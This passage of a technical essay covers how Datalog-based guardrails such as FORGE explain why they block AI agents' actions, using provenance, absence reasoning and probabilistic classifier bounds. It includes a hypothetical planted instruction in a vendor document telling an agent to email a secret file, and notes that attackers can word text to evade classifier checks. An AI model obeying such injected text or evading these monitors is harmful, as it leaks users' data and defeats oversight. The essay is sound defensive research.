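The method first collects the downward closure of the answer, which is every rule application that could be used in a proof of that answer. For the email, the closure has seven rule applications: two of R1, two of R2, and one each of R3, R4 and R5. A Datalog engine can compute this closure by running a slightly modified version of the rules.

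The next step is to write a formula whose solutions are the unambiguous proof DAGs inside the closure. The formula requires a well-formed graph with the answer as its root, no cycles, and a valid rule application for every derived fact. For the email, the only real choice is which application of R2 derives `Tainted(e5)`. Suppose the solver picks the vendor document. The method outputs W₂ and adds a condition that excludes this exact set:

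not x, or not u2, or not d2, or not s4, or not d4, or u3, or d3

The solver's next solution gives W₃. After the method excludes that set too, the formula has no solutions left, so the list is complete.

Some sets in such a list may contain unnecessary facts, because unambiguous proofs can contain them. To avoid this, a guardrail can shrink each set to a minimal witness before adding the condition, then omit the parts of the condition that lack "not". For W₂, it would drop "or u3, or d3". The shorter condition excludes every set that contains W₂, so the solver never returns W₂ with extra facts. It excludes no other minimal witness, because one minimal witness never contains another.

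The paper reports timings for a program analysis on databases of 68,000 to 6.8 million facts. The tests ran on a laptop and used five random answers per database. Building the closure and the formula took seconds for databases of up to 680,000 facts. For the two largest databases, it took between half a minute and a minute, nearly all of it spent on the closure. After that, most explanations took less than a millisecond each. The tests stopped after 10,000 explanations or five minutes, so they show that the method can produce many explanations quickly, but they don't show that it can always list them all.

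### Circuits

How-provenance has a similar size problem, because a polynomial written out in full has a term for every combination of facts. A circuit stores the polynomial as a network of additions and multiplications in which later steps can reuse earlier results. In 2014, Deutch, Milo, Roy and Tannen proved that a circuit of polynomial size always exists when the semiring is absorptive. Fan, Koutris and Roy start from this result in *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025).

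The 20-event run shows how much space a circuit can save. Let Tᵢ be the taint label of event i, and let dᵢⱼ be the label of its dependency on event j. Then T₁ is the label of the untrusted input, and for every later event

Tᵢ = the sum of dᵢⱼ·Tⱼ over all earlier events j

The taint labels take 190 multiplications and 171 additions. The secrecy labels take the same number of each, and R5 adds two multiplications. A circuit with 724 operations therefore represents all the nearly 69 billion proof trees. Since no event depends on itself, this circuit works in any commutative semiring.

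A written-out expression, which Fan and colleagues call a "formula", can't reuse results in this way. For a class of rules that includes R1 and R2, and for absorptive semirings where a·a = a, they show that a formula can have polynomial size only if the number of evaluation rounds has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the database. Taint can travel along a chain of any length, so no such limit exists. A guardrail that keeps the full record should therefore store the circuit and never expand it into a formula.

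A single pass through the circuit computes the minimum cost or the best probability. Computing the minimal witnesses can take much longer, because every one must be written out and a small circuit can represent exponentially many.

### What has to happen before the action

A guardrail only has to compute the verdict before the action, and the explanation can come later. If the guardrail saves the base facts and the policy version, it can rerun the rules and get the same derived facts, since the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result. It can wait to compute witness lists, circuits and responsibility scores until an auditor asks for them. The denial message is more urgent, because the agent may be waiting for it before trying something else, but one proof or one removal set is usually enough.

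The guardrail could also run the plain rules for each action and repeat the evaluation with annotations only after a denial. If annotated evaluation takes 1.31 times as long as plain evaluation, as in the Soufflé tests, and all evaluations are of similar size, annotating everything adds the time of 0.31 plain evaluations per action, while repeating adds the time of 1.31 per blocked action. Repeating therefore takes less total time as long as the guardrail blocks fewer than about 24% of actions.

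### Checking a finished proof

A fast Datalog engine is complicated and may contain bugs, but a much simpler program can use a proof tree to check one of its results. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues built such a checker in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. They proved in Lean that the checker accepts a proof tree exactly when the tree is valid.

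The checker looks up each leaf in the database. For every other node, it looks for a rule that fits the node and its children, with each variable standing for the same value throughout. Take the node `Tainted(e5)` with the children `DependsOn(e5, e2)` and `Tainted(e2)`. R2 fits, with e standing for e5 and d for e2. If the second child were `Tainted(e3)`, d would have to stand for both e2 and e3, and the checker would reject the proof.

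Tantow and colleagues also accept proofs as graphs, because a tree can repeat the same subproof exponentially many times. In their example, a rule that extends a path by one step needs two facts, both of which depend on the same shorter path. Each step therefore doubles the size of the tree, while a graph needs only one copy of each shorter path. The checker must check that the graph has no cycles. Otherwise, the operations and development teams could each prove their authority from the other's, without any appointment to support either claim. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) instead embeds Datalog in Lean, which checks the resulting proofs itself.

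A guardrail could attach a proof of this kind to every denial, and an auditor could check it without trusting the engine that produced it, though they would still have to trust the base facts. The checker by Tantow and colleagues handles only rules without negation, so it can't confirm a block under the rule `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`. A proof of that denial would have to show that there was no approval, and a tree whose leaves are all base facts can't show that a fact is absent.

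## How can a block be explained by something that did not happen?

FORGE's approval rule fires when a fact is absent:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Suppose an agent attempts a protected call, e10, without approval. The only base fact in the denial's proof is `ProtectedAPICall(e10)`, so ordinary why-provenance returns just that fact. An approved call has the same kind of fact, so the explanation doesn't show that e10 was blocked because it lacked approval.

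Such blocks are common. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with one policy for an airline and one for a shop. Over 1,968 trials, FORGE denied 246 tool calls. The largest category was missing verification or consent, with 85 calls. In the shop, 29 of these calls came before the agent had checked that a product was available, 27 lacked the customer's confirmation, and 18 came before the customer had logged in. Absence matters in other categories too. FORGE denied 22 airline calls for adding bags that the customer had not requested, under a rule with the condition `not UserRequestedBags()`. (A call can fall into more than one category.)

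An explanation by absence is also harder to check. A reviewer can confirm W₂, the explanation of the blocked email through the vendor document, by looking up five facts, but confirming that nobody approved e10 requires trusting that the record is complete. If a supervisor approves the call by phone, FORGE will find no approval. Palumbo and colleagues also report that when a monitored function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may evaluate the policy before the tasks' events reach the event graph. It would then miss any approval among those events.

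### Removing a fact can create a violation

Finding a minimal witness by dropping facts one at a time can give a false explanation when a policy contains negation. Suppose the company also treats emails to outside addresses as protected calls, and a supervisor has approved the email e5. The approval rule then does not fire, and the toxic-flow rule R5 is the only reason for the block.

If the procedure tests the approval first, it removes the approval, because R5 still denies the email without it. But with the approval gone, the approval rule denies the email too. The procedure can then remove all seven toxic-flow facts and the email is still denied, so it ends with {`ProtectedAPICall(e5)`}. A reader would conclude that the email lacked an approval, when it had one.

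A guardrail can avoid this by evaluating the negated conditions on the full record before it drops anything from it. It adds a fact `NoApproval(a)` for every action that has no approval, and the rule tests for that fact instead of `not HasApproval(a)`. Stratified negation makes this possible because the engine finishes computing `HasApproval` before it evaluates `Deny`. The rewritten rules contain no negation, so the procedure works again. It returns W₂ or W₃ for the email and {`ProtectedAPICall(e10)`, `NoApproval(e10)`} for the unapproved call.

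Some recent tools leave out the negated condition. Dietrich and Hassanshahi's identifiers in DALEQ do not record it, and Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, say that their version for Python packages ignores negated premises. They regard this mainly as a user-interface issue, since the verdict is still correct and an engineer can read the rule. That is reasonable for their tool, where a negated condition typically checks only that no other rule has removed a piece of metadata. In the approval rule, however, the negated condition is the reason for the block.

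### Why was there no approval?

`NoApproval(e10)` records the absence but doesn't explain it. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) treats asking why a fact is missing from a query's result as asking why it is present in the result of the opposite query. The system goes through every way a rule could have derived the missing fact and shows which conditions failed. In the paper's example, a query finds pairs of cities connected by train with exactly one change, and the pair Seattle to New York is missing from the result. The database contains four cities, so PUG shows four failed derivations, one for each possible place to change trains.

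To apply this to the protected call, suppose the policy defines an approval as follows:

```
HasApproval(a) :- DependsOn(a, m), Approval(m).
```

Two events came before the call: the user's request, e8, and a supervisor's approval, e9, which went to a different agent. The rule could have used either for m.

| Event tried as m | `DependsOn(e10, m)` | `Approval(m)` |
|---|---|---|
| e8, the user's request | present | missing |
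| e9, the approval sent to another agent | missing | present |

PUG keeps only the failed conditions, so it explains the block by showing that e8 is not an approval and e10 does not depend on e9. A reader learns that a supervisor did approve something, but the approval never reached this agent.

In Palumbo and colleagues' test with agents that query a drug database, FORGE blocked 40 calls in 15 trials because every new session needed its own approval. The policy permits a query only if a rule derives `Allow(a)`. When no rule does, the default blocks the query without deriving `Deny(a)`, so there is no proof of a denial to examine. The only way to explain the block is to show why no rule derived `Allow(a)`.

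PUG accepts rules with negation, but not recursive rules or rules that compute totals.

### Too many absences to list

A missing fact usually has far more failed derivations than an existing fact has successful ones. If the approval rule also required the approver to be a supervisor, a run with 100 events and 50 employees would give 5,000 combinations of message and approver to rule out.

Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)*, illustrate the problem with Airbnb rental data. An analyst wants to know why a search found no shared rooms in one Seattle neighborhood on a certain night. A toy version of the database, with six listings and four availability records, gives 2,160 failed derivations, and the full database gives about 15 trillion. Some systems return just one of these, such as the fact that listing 8403 was not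 available for $130 that night. Lee and colleagues point out that the analyst's manager is unlikely to accept that as an explanation.

The system summarizes the failures with patterns, which are derivations with placeholders for some of the values. One pattern covers every shared room in an apartment in that neighborhood and shows that the listing exists but was not available at any price. On the full database, this pattern covers about 12.8% of the failed derivations. The system returns a limited number of patterns, chosen for how many derivations they cover and how many specific values they contain. It generates derivations at random and discards any whose answer exists, so it never builds the full list of failures. This works because a random derivation almost always leads to a missing answer.

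In a guardrail, the most useful pattern may cover few of the failures. Suppose 100 messages reached the protected call, none of them an approval, and the supervisor's approval went to the wrong agent. The pattern "m reached the call but was not an approval" covers 100 of the 101 failures. A summary based on coverage alone could omit the misdirected approval, which is the failure a reviewer would want to see. Rewarding specific values helps, because a pattern for this failure can include the value e9.

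### Variables for absence

Provenance polynomials have no operation for "not". Researchers who tried to add one, usually a form of subtraction, produced several incompatible versions. Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, instead give each fact two variables, p for its presence and p̄ for its absence. They add one law, p·p̄ = 0, because no proof can use a fact as both present and absent.

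Before computing the polynomial, the method moves every "not" inward until it applies to a single fact. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and "there is no m" becomes "for every m, not". As before, "or" becomes addition and "and" becomes multiplication. "For every" becomes a product over all possible values.

Let c stand for `ProtectedAPICall(e10)`, d8 and d9 for the call's dependencies on e8 and e9, and a8 and a9 for the facts that e8 and e9 are approvals. The call lacks approval if, for each earlier event, either the call doesn't depend on it or it isn't an approval:

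Deny(e10) = c·(d̄8 + ā8)·(d̄9 + ā9)

The call does depend on e8, and e9 is an approval, so d̄8 and ā9 are 0. That leaves

Deny(e10) = c·ā8·d̄9

This single monomial contains the same explanation as PUG's table, plus the call itself. It also allows the same substitutions as ordinary polynomials. For example, if a reviewer is certain of c, 95% confident that e8 contains no approval, and 80% confident that e9 never reached the agent, the proof's score is 0.95·0.8 = 0.76.

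The extra law matters when some facts are still undecided. Grädel and Tannen take a graph with three nodes and five edges that may or may not exist, and ask when no node dominates the others. Multiplying out the answer gives 48 monomials. The law removes 14 of them because each requires some edge to be both present and absent.

Grädel and Tannen's *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) extends the method to logics with recursion, which PUG doesn't handle. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) defines paired versions of shorter records, including why-provenance, though the same construction doesn't work for lineage. In the paired version of why-provenance, the unapproved call would have the single explanation {c, ā8, d̄9}.

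### What would have changed the decision?

Paired variables can also show how to avoid a block. To get the conditions under which the approval rule would not deny e10, swap addition with multiplication and replace each variable with its partner:

not Deny(e10) = c̄ + d8·a8 + d9·a9

The record gives the values of three of these variables. The call is protected, so c̄ is 0, and d8 and a9 are present, so both can be set to 1. This leaves a8 + d9, which means FORGE would not have blocked the call if the user's request had been an approval (a8) or if the supervisor's approval had reached the agent (d9). Grädel and Tannen call this reverse provenance analysis. Other researchers have since used paired variables to repair missing query answers, as *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* reports.

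Logicians call a closely related search abduction. Given rules P, facts D and a goal G that doesn't follow from them, abduction looks for a set H of additional facts that, together with P and D, imply G. These facts come from a list fixed in advance, and H usually can't include any that are unnecessary. In 2008, Becker and Nanz proposed using abduction to explain why an authorization policy had refused a request.

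For the goal `HasApproval(e10)`, abduction without any restriction on H finds the same two answers, {`Approval(e8)`} and {`DependsOn(e10, e9)`}. Neither is acceptable as advice, because relabelling the user's request as an approval would falsify the record, and reusing another agent's approval may be what the policy is meant to prevent. The list of permitted facts should therefore contain only those that someone may legitimately bring about. Here that would be a new approval from a supervisor, followed by a second attempt at the call that depends on it.

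The right goal is that no rule derives `Deny(e5)`. Suppose the outside email had been unapproved as well as tainted and secret. An approval would satisfy the approval rule, but R5 would still block the email. To lift the block, the user would need an approval and would also have to leave out either the secret file or both untrusted sources. When a policy uses negation, lifting a block can therefore require adding some events and removing others.

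### An edit with no later scan

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE with a coding agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The agent can publish its work with the command `git push`, and the policy blocks the push unless security scans have passed since every edit. With shorter names, the rules for one of these scans are:

```
Covered(e)   :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
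Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Uncovered(e).
```

The scan has to depend on the edit, so the agent can't run the scan first and make its changes afterward. Here the negation is nested: FORGE blocks the push if there is some edit such that every scan either failed or doesn't depend on that edit. In paired variables, with b for the push, rₑ for edit e, pₛ for scan s having passed, and dₛₑ for the scan depending on the edit,

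Deny(a) = b · the sum over edits e of [ rₑ · the product over scans s of (p̄ₛ + d̄ₛₑ) ]

In Palumbo and colleagues' demonstration, a user asks for a search feature in a small web application. The agent writes code that inserts the user's text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The unit tests pass because they don't cover this flaw. FORGE blocks the push because no scan has run. The agent runs a scan, which finds the flaw. The agent then rewrites the code and scans it again. FORGE allows the push once this scan and a separate scan for leaked passwords and keys have passed.

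If the agent had tried to push again right after the failed scan, ordinary why-provenance would have given the same explanation as before: the push and the edit. The paired record separates the possible cases for an edit e and a scan s:

| What happened | Record of the denial |
|---|---|
| No scan has run | b·rₑ |
| A scan ran after the edit and failed | b·rₑ·p̄ₛ |
| A scan passed, but before the edit | b·rₑ·d̄ₛₑ |

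If s ranges only over the scans on record and there are none, the product is empty and equals 1, so the provenance doesn't show that a scan is missing. PUG has a similar limitation because it builds missing facts only from values in the database or the query, and a scan that never ran has no identifier in either. A guardrail should therefore report the general condition, "no passing scan after this edit", and add any near misses as detail, such as a scan that failed or ran before the edit.

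### Unscanned edits that add up

The push rule alone would let the agent pile up changes and scan them all at the end, when mistakes are harder to trace. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that adds up the lines changed in every edit that has not been followed by a passing scan. Once the total exceeds 1,000, FORGE blocks further edits until a scan passes.

Suppose three unscanned edits in a row changed 600, 300 and 500 lines. The total is 1,400, so FORGE blocks the next edit. An ordinary polynomial can't represent this total, because it treats facts as alternatives or as joint conditions, whereas here each edit changes the total. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) proves that labels on whole rows can't give correct sums and still allow substitution afterward. It proves the same for maximums. If the values are 10 and 20, the maximum is 10 only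 when the row with 20 is absent, but adding a fact can never turn a polynomial from true to false.

Their solution attaches variables to the numbers themselves. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ mean that each edit exists and remains unscanned. The total is then the formal expression

y₁⊗600 + y₂⊗300 + y₃⊗500

where ⊗ ties a number to the variable it depends on. Setting all three variables to 1 gives 1,400. Setting y₃ to 0 gives 900. The policy then compares the total with a limit, and that comparison has no truth value until the variables have values. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep such a comparison as a new variable in its own right. With i for the fact that the blocked action is an edit, the denial becomes

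Deny(a) = i·[y₁⊗600 + y₂⊗300 + y₃⊗500 > 1000]

From this record, a guardrail can identify the edits responsible. The 600-line and 500-line edits together exceed the limit, and no other pair does, so they form the only minimal witness among the edits. A scan covering either of them would reduce the total to 800 or 900 lines and lift the block. A scan covering only the 300-line edit would leave 1,100 lines, still over the limit. Because no edit has a negative size, adding unscanned edits cannot lower the total, so the procedure that drops facts one at a time works here as long as the guardrail keeps the scan results fixed.

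Minimal witnesses become useless as an explanation when there are many small edits. Suppose the agent made 99 unscanned edits of 10 lines each, 990 in total, and then one of 500 lines. The large edit and any 51 of the small ones would exceed the limit, which gives about 5·10²⁸ minimal witnesses, while the formal sum has only 100 terms. Amsterdamer and colleagues guarantee that their records grow only polynomially with the size of the database, whereas a list of every possible total could grow exponentially. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) obtains such expressions by rewriting the query, so the method isn't tied to one database system. For a person, the best explanation is probably the total, the limit and the largest edits.

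### Absence within a time limit

A policy might let approvals expire, for example by requiring one within the ten minutes before a call. FORGE has no built-in way to express that. Its rules can compare timestamps, but the policy's author has to manage them by hand. Palumbo and colleagues list temporal operators, which would let a rule refer to a time interval directly, as future work.

Monitors based on temporal logic already have such operators, and some produce proofs. In 2023, Lima and colleagues published a monitor for metric temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "at some point in the last ten minutes". The monitor outputs a proof tree with each verdict, whether the policy was satisfied or violated.

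To prove that no approval occurred in an interval, a monitor has to show that each entry recorded in it was not an approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a call at minute 0, other messages arrive at minutes 5, 8 and 11, and the agent makes the call at minute 12. The ten-minute window starts at minute 2, so the proof has four parts, one for each of the entries at minutes 5, 8, 11 and 12. The approval at minute 0 is outside the window and can't satisfy the rule, but a guardrail should still mention it because the person who gave it will wonder why it didn't count.

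Such a proof gets longer as more events fall within the window, but a program can check it. Lima and colleagues built a checker and verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle, much as Tantow and colleagues did for Datalog in Lean.

Rules that require a later event are harder to enforce. If a policy requires a review within an hour after each push, a monitor can detect a violation only once the hour has passed without a review. By then a guardrail can no longer stop that push, but it can block the next one, with the missing review as the reason.

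## What if the rule rests on a classifier's judgement?

Some policies depend on what a text means, and Datalog rules can't determine that. FORGE handles these cases with foreign functions, which are ordinary code that the Datalog engine calls while it evaluates a rule. One of them, `llm_check`, sends a question and a text to a language model and returns true or false.

Palumbo and colleagues use it in OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. In their setup, one agent has access to Alex's private conversations and another deals with Alex's manager. When the manager asks whether Alex is free this week, the private agent drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with parents and stress over a failed client pitch. The policy blocks replies that give reasons for Alex's absence. With shorter names and a shorter question, the rule is:

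```
Deny(a) :- PrivateReply(a, text),
           llm_check("Does this text give reasons for unavailability?", text).
```

FORGE blocks the draft, and the agent's second attempt lists only the times when Alex is busy or free. The leaves of the denial's proof tree are the reply and the fact that `llm_check` returned true. The tree doesn't show whether the appointments, the dinner or the stress led to that result.

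An administrator could get a more detailed proof by splitting the question into separate checks for medical, family and emotional reasons. The draft would then have up to three proofs, each naming a category. But this takes three model calls instead of one, and each call is another chance of a false alarm.

Even with a single question, a guardrail can save enough for a reviewer to examine the judgement:

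| Saved with the leaf | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact text | The reviewer can read it and disagree with the model |
| The question, word for word | A small change in wording can change the answer |
| The model's version and settings | If the model turns out to be faulty, the team can find every block that relied on it |
| The score and the cutoff, if there are any | The reviewer can tell a borderline case from a clear one |
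| The answer | Later explanations can reuse it |

The saved answer matters because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. If a guardrail called the model again while looking for a minimal witness, the denial could disappear because the model's answer changed, even if the denial didn't depend on the fact the guardrail had just dropped.

### Two doubtful messages

Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, which a Datalog guardrail has to turn into true or false by applying a cutoff. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example of how this can lose important information. A policy blocks a call to an outside service if the call depends on a message that refers to XYZ Corp. One user message contains unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon",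 and the next asks for a press release based on them. Because it is unclear which company is involved, the classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of referring to XYZ Corp and the second 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.50 for each message, both scores become false and the call goes through.

The policy needs only one of the messages to refer to XYZ Corp, and the probability of that is

P(first or second) = 0.45 + 0.25 − P(both)

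The two scores don't determine P(both), so the answer depends on how the judgements are related:

| Relation between the two judgements | P(both) | P(first or second) |
|---|---|---|
| The second is true only when the first is | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.1125 | 0.5875 |
| Never both true | 0 | 0.70 |

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply the cutoff once, to the final probability, and use the highest value consistent with the available information about how the judgements are related. With no such information, that value is 0.70, so the guardrail blocks the call. If the judgements are known only to be positively correlated, it falls to 0.5875, which is still above the 0.50 cutoff. The block is a precaution, because the true probability could be as low as 0.45. An explanation should state which assumption produced the number.

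Assuming that inputs are independent can give badly wrong probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, a version of Datalog that accepts partial information about correlations. In a simplified medical example, assuming independence gives a 0.07% probability of heart disease, while the correct range is 1.5% to 2.1%. A similar error can occur with agents. If an agent runs a redaction tool twice on the same file, and the tool misses 10% of cases, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both runs fail. But the second run will probably miss whatever the first one missed, so the risk stays near 10%.

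### Computing the worst case

Solko-Breslin and colleagues first give each base fact a lower and an upper probability. For a tool, they suggest testing it on cases with known answers and calculating a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. A tool with no failures in 100 tests would still get an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence.

The next step is to turn the run into a derivation graph, which links each derived fact to the facts it came from. In their example, an agent redacts the file a, merges the result with the file b, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside vendor. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The copy is sensitive if a is sensitive and redaction fails, or if b is sensitive:

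copy = a·r + b

Here r stands for a failed redaction. The probability that several facts all hold is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one of several alternatives holds is at most the sum of theirs. So the first proof contributes at most 0.1, the second at most 0.2, and the worst case is 0.30. This occurs if redaction fails only when a is sensitive and b is not. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A company that blocks at 30% or more would stop the file if it used the worst case and send it if it assumed independence.

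Applying these limits one step at a time can overstate the risk when branches share a fact. If an agent copies b twice and merges the copies, adding the limits gives 0.4, but the merged file is sensitive only if b is, which has probability 0.2. The exact method avoids this by using a linear program over the whole graph, with one variable for the probability of each combination of true and false facts. The example has three base facts and three derived facts (the redacted, merged and copied files), so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The rules make 56 of them impossible. The other eight probabilities must add up to 1 and match the three given probabilities. Solving the program gives the values that make a leak most likely.

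With 20 facts there are over a million combinations. The method that needs less computation, a semidefinite program, keeps only the probabilities of the 20 individual facts and the 190 pairs of facts. This is enough to state the rules, because any derivation graph can be rewritten, by adding intermediate facts, so that each derived fact depends directly on at most two others. The method also requires the table of probabilities to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every genuine table satisfies. Some impossible tables satisfy it too, so the resulting bound can be higher than the exact worst case, but never lower.

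### How well the bound works

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 runs of shell commands from the benchmark Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 agent runs from ATBench. They generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates at random. A block counted as correct if the exact worst case exceeded the chosen threshold. On Intercode, with a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Blocks that were correct | Required blocks that it made |
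|---|---|---|
| A separate cutoff for each fact | 100% | 70.2% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 100% | 70.2% |
| Praline | 97.9% | 100% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |

The last column favors worst-case methods, because the test defines a required block by the worst case. A method that never underestimates the worst case must score 100%. The bound that takes less computation stays close to the exact one in these results, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent. They also cover only small cases, since Solko-Breslin and colleagues left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules in total. Part of the sampling method's shortfall came from drawing probabilities below the upper bounds. When it used the upper bounds, it made 83.0% of the required blocks.

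Assuming independence can also cause needless blocks. In another test, all the input files were positively correlated and the threshold was 0.2. Only 60.6% of the sampling method's blocks were correct, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program, which could use the information about correlation.

The semidefinite program took 0.221 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.303 for ATBench, while Praline took about 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. Praline was faster on six tasks about side channels (unintended leaks from cryptographic software), taking 0.33 seconds while the semidefinite program took 1.9. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, FORGE's ordinary yes-or-no rules took a median of less than a millisecond.

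Long runs are a more serious problem because small probabilities add up. Suppose 20 messages each have a 3% chance of referring to XYZ Corp. The worst-case probability that at least one does is 0.60, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.50 would block the call, even though the probability would be only 0.46 if the messages were independent. With 34 such messages, the worst case reaches 1.0. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can drift to 1.0 like this. FORGE's event graph would make the drift worse because it links each new model message to the whole history.

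### Which message caused the block?

Neither message about Project Horizon would have been enough to trigger the block alone, because their scores of 0.45 and 0.25 are both below the threshold. Ordinary why-provenance suggests otherwise, because the messages are alternatives in the rule and each gets its own explanation. For a probabilistic block, a witness must be a set of facts whose bound exceeds the threshold when every other uncertain fact is false. The only witness here is the pair of messages. The unscanned edits of 600 and 500 lines likewise exceeded the limit only together.

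Removing either message would lift the block, so both have a causal responsibility of 1, even though one message's score is nearly twice the other's. The witness and the responsibility values don't show this difference, so an explanation also has to list how much each message contributed.

One candidate is the best single proof, which the best-probability semiring finds. This proof contains the first message and has a probability of 0.45, which would have allowed the call. *Scallop* (2023) describes a programming language that can keep up to k of the most probable proofs and compute the final probability from them. A larger k gives more detail but takes longer. With k = 2, it would keep both messages and, assuming independence, return 0.5875.

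Choosing k in advance is hard. With the 20 messages at 3%, the worst-case bound passes 0.50 only when an explanation includes 17 of them. *Provenance for Probabilistic Logic Programs*, by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, presents a system called P3 that, instead of fixing k, looks for a small set of proofs whose combined probability is within a given error of the full result. This can still fail near a threshold. With an allowed error of 0.15, P3 could drop the second message because the probability would fall only from 0.5875 to 0.45, but the remaining proof would no longer justify the block. A guardrail should instead add proofs until their combined bound exceeds the threshold, and it should merge proofs that lead back to the same message.

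The other candidate is the change in the bound when one fact is removed. P3 has a related measure, influence, which is the probability of the result if the fact is certainly true minus the probability if it is certainly false. For the two messages, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Influence, assuming independence | 0.75 | 0.55 |
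| Fall in probability if removed, assuming independence | 0.3375 | 0.1375 |
| Fall in the worst-case bound if removed | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Influence shows where a change in the score would matter most, which helps a reviewer decide what to check first. The fall in the bound better explains why this call was blocked, because it uses the scores the guardrail had and the number it compared with the threshold. It takes one extra calculation per fact. At the speeds measured on the agent benchmarks, 20 facts would take four to six seconds, which is acceptable after a block.

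These falls aren't shares of a total. In the redaction example, removing b lowers the bound by 0.2, and removing either a or the redaction failure lowers it by 0.1. The falls add up to 0.4, more than the bound of 0.3, because the proof through a needs both a and the failure. The measure can also make every message appear to contribute nothing. With 40 messages at 3% each, the probabilities add up to 1.2, and the bound is capped at 1.0. Removing any one message leaves a sum of 1.17, so the bound doesn't change.

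A guardrail can avoid that result by first finding a minimal witness. To do this, it drops messages, starting with those with the lowest scores, while keeping the bound above the threshold. As before, this requires rules without negation. Of the 40 messages, 17 would remain, with a bound of 0.51, and removing any one of them would lower the bound to 0.48. For the press release, the explanation would give the bound of 0.70, the threshold of 0.50, both messages, and the bound without the first message (0.25) and without the second (0.45).

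### A correct proof from a false premise

None of these measures can show that a score is right. If `llm_check` had wrongly returned true for a text that listed only times, a proof checker would still accept the denial of Alex's reply. The proof shows only that the model classified the text as containing reasons, so the explanation should report that classification rather than state that the text contained reasons.

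A case study by P3's designers shows how provenance can help with such an error. A program had to name the building in a photo of horses in front of a church, and it answered "barn". It derived its answers using word-similarity scores from Word2Vec, a learned model of word meanings. The derivations showed that "barn" and "cross" had a similarity of 0.30, while "church" and "cross" had only 0.09. P3 then calculated that raising the second score by 0.42, to 0.51, would bring "church" level with "barn", and the researchers made that change.

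P3 identified the suspicious score, but the researchers had to know that the building was a church and that the score was too low. The new value was calculated backward from the desired answer, so it isn't evidence of how similar the two words are. A guardrail could make the same calculation for the press release. Assuming independence, lowering the first message's score from 0.45 to 0.33 would bring the probability down to the threshold. A reviewer would then know how large an error would have changed the verdict, but would still have to read the message to find out whether there was one.

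Attackers make this harder because they can look for texts that a classifier misjudges. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, and leave testing that assumption to others. Their bound is valid only if the probabilities given for the base facts are valid. Palumbo and colleagues say that the error rates of `llm_check` under attack are an open problem, and that it would be a privacy breach if `llm_check` missed a cleverly worded mention of a doctor's appointment.

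When the classifier misses a violation, the guardrail issues no denial, so there is no proof to examine afterward. If the guardrail saves the text, question and answer only when it blocks something, it will have no record of the judgement that let the reply through. It should save them for every check, including those that return false.

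## Do the flagged messages explain why the agent acted?

Suppose the vendor document, e2, contained a planted instruction to email the secret file to an outside address, while the web page, e3, was a harmless product listing that the model ignored. The denial would still have one witness through each source, and both would correctly explain the verdict. But someone who read the witness through e3 as an explanation of why the agent tried to send the email would wrongly blame the web page.

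Witnesses, removal sets and database responsibility show what the rule's verdict depended on. They come from deleting a fact from the database and rerunning the rules, which doesn't involve running the model. To find out what the agent's action depended on, you can delete a document from the model's context and rerun the model.

### Which links a system records

FORGE's links to the whole message history show what the model received, but not which parts it used. The link between a user's message and the one before it is even weaker, and Palumbo and colleagues say it is not a true causal claim. If the agent summarizes the vendor document and the user replies by asking it to email a colleague about lunch, rule R2 marks the user's own request as tainted. A proof can then link that email to the vendor document through the request, even if the user never read the summary.

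Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, sort the links in an agent's trace by how a system obtains them. The software running the agent can record a link as it happens, someone can infer it afterward, or the agent can declare it. The main kinds are:

| Link | Meaning | How a system obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | A step read an item or produced one | Recorded |
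| Update | A new version of an item replaced an old one | Recorded if the memory store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | Recorded if the software starts the step in response to an event, otherwise inferred |
| Depend-on | Something shaped a step's behavior or arguments | Always inferred |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | One item's content backs up, conflicts with or cancels another's | Inferred by a judge or declared by the agent |

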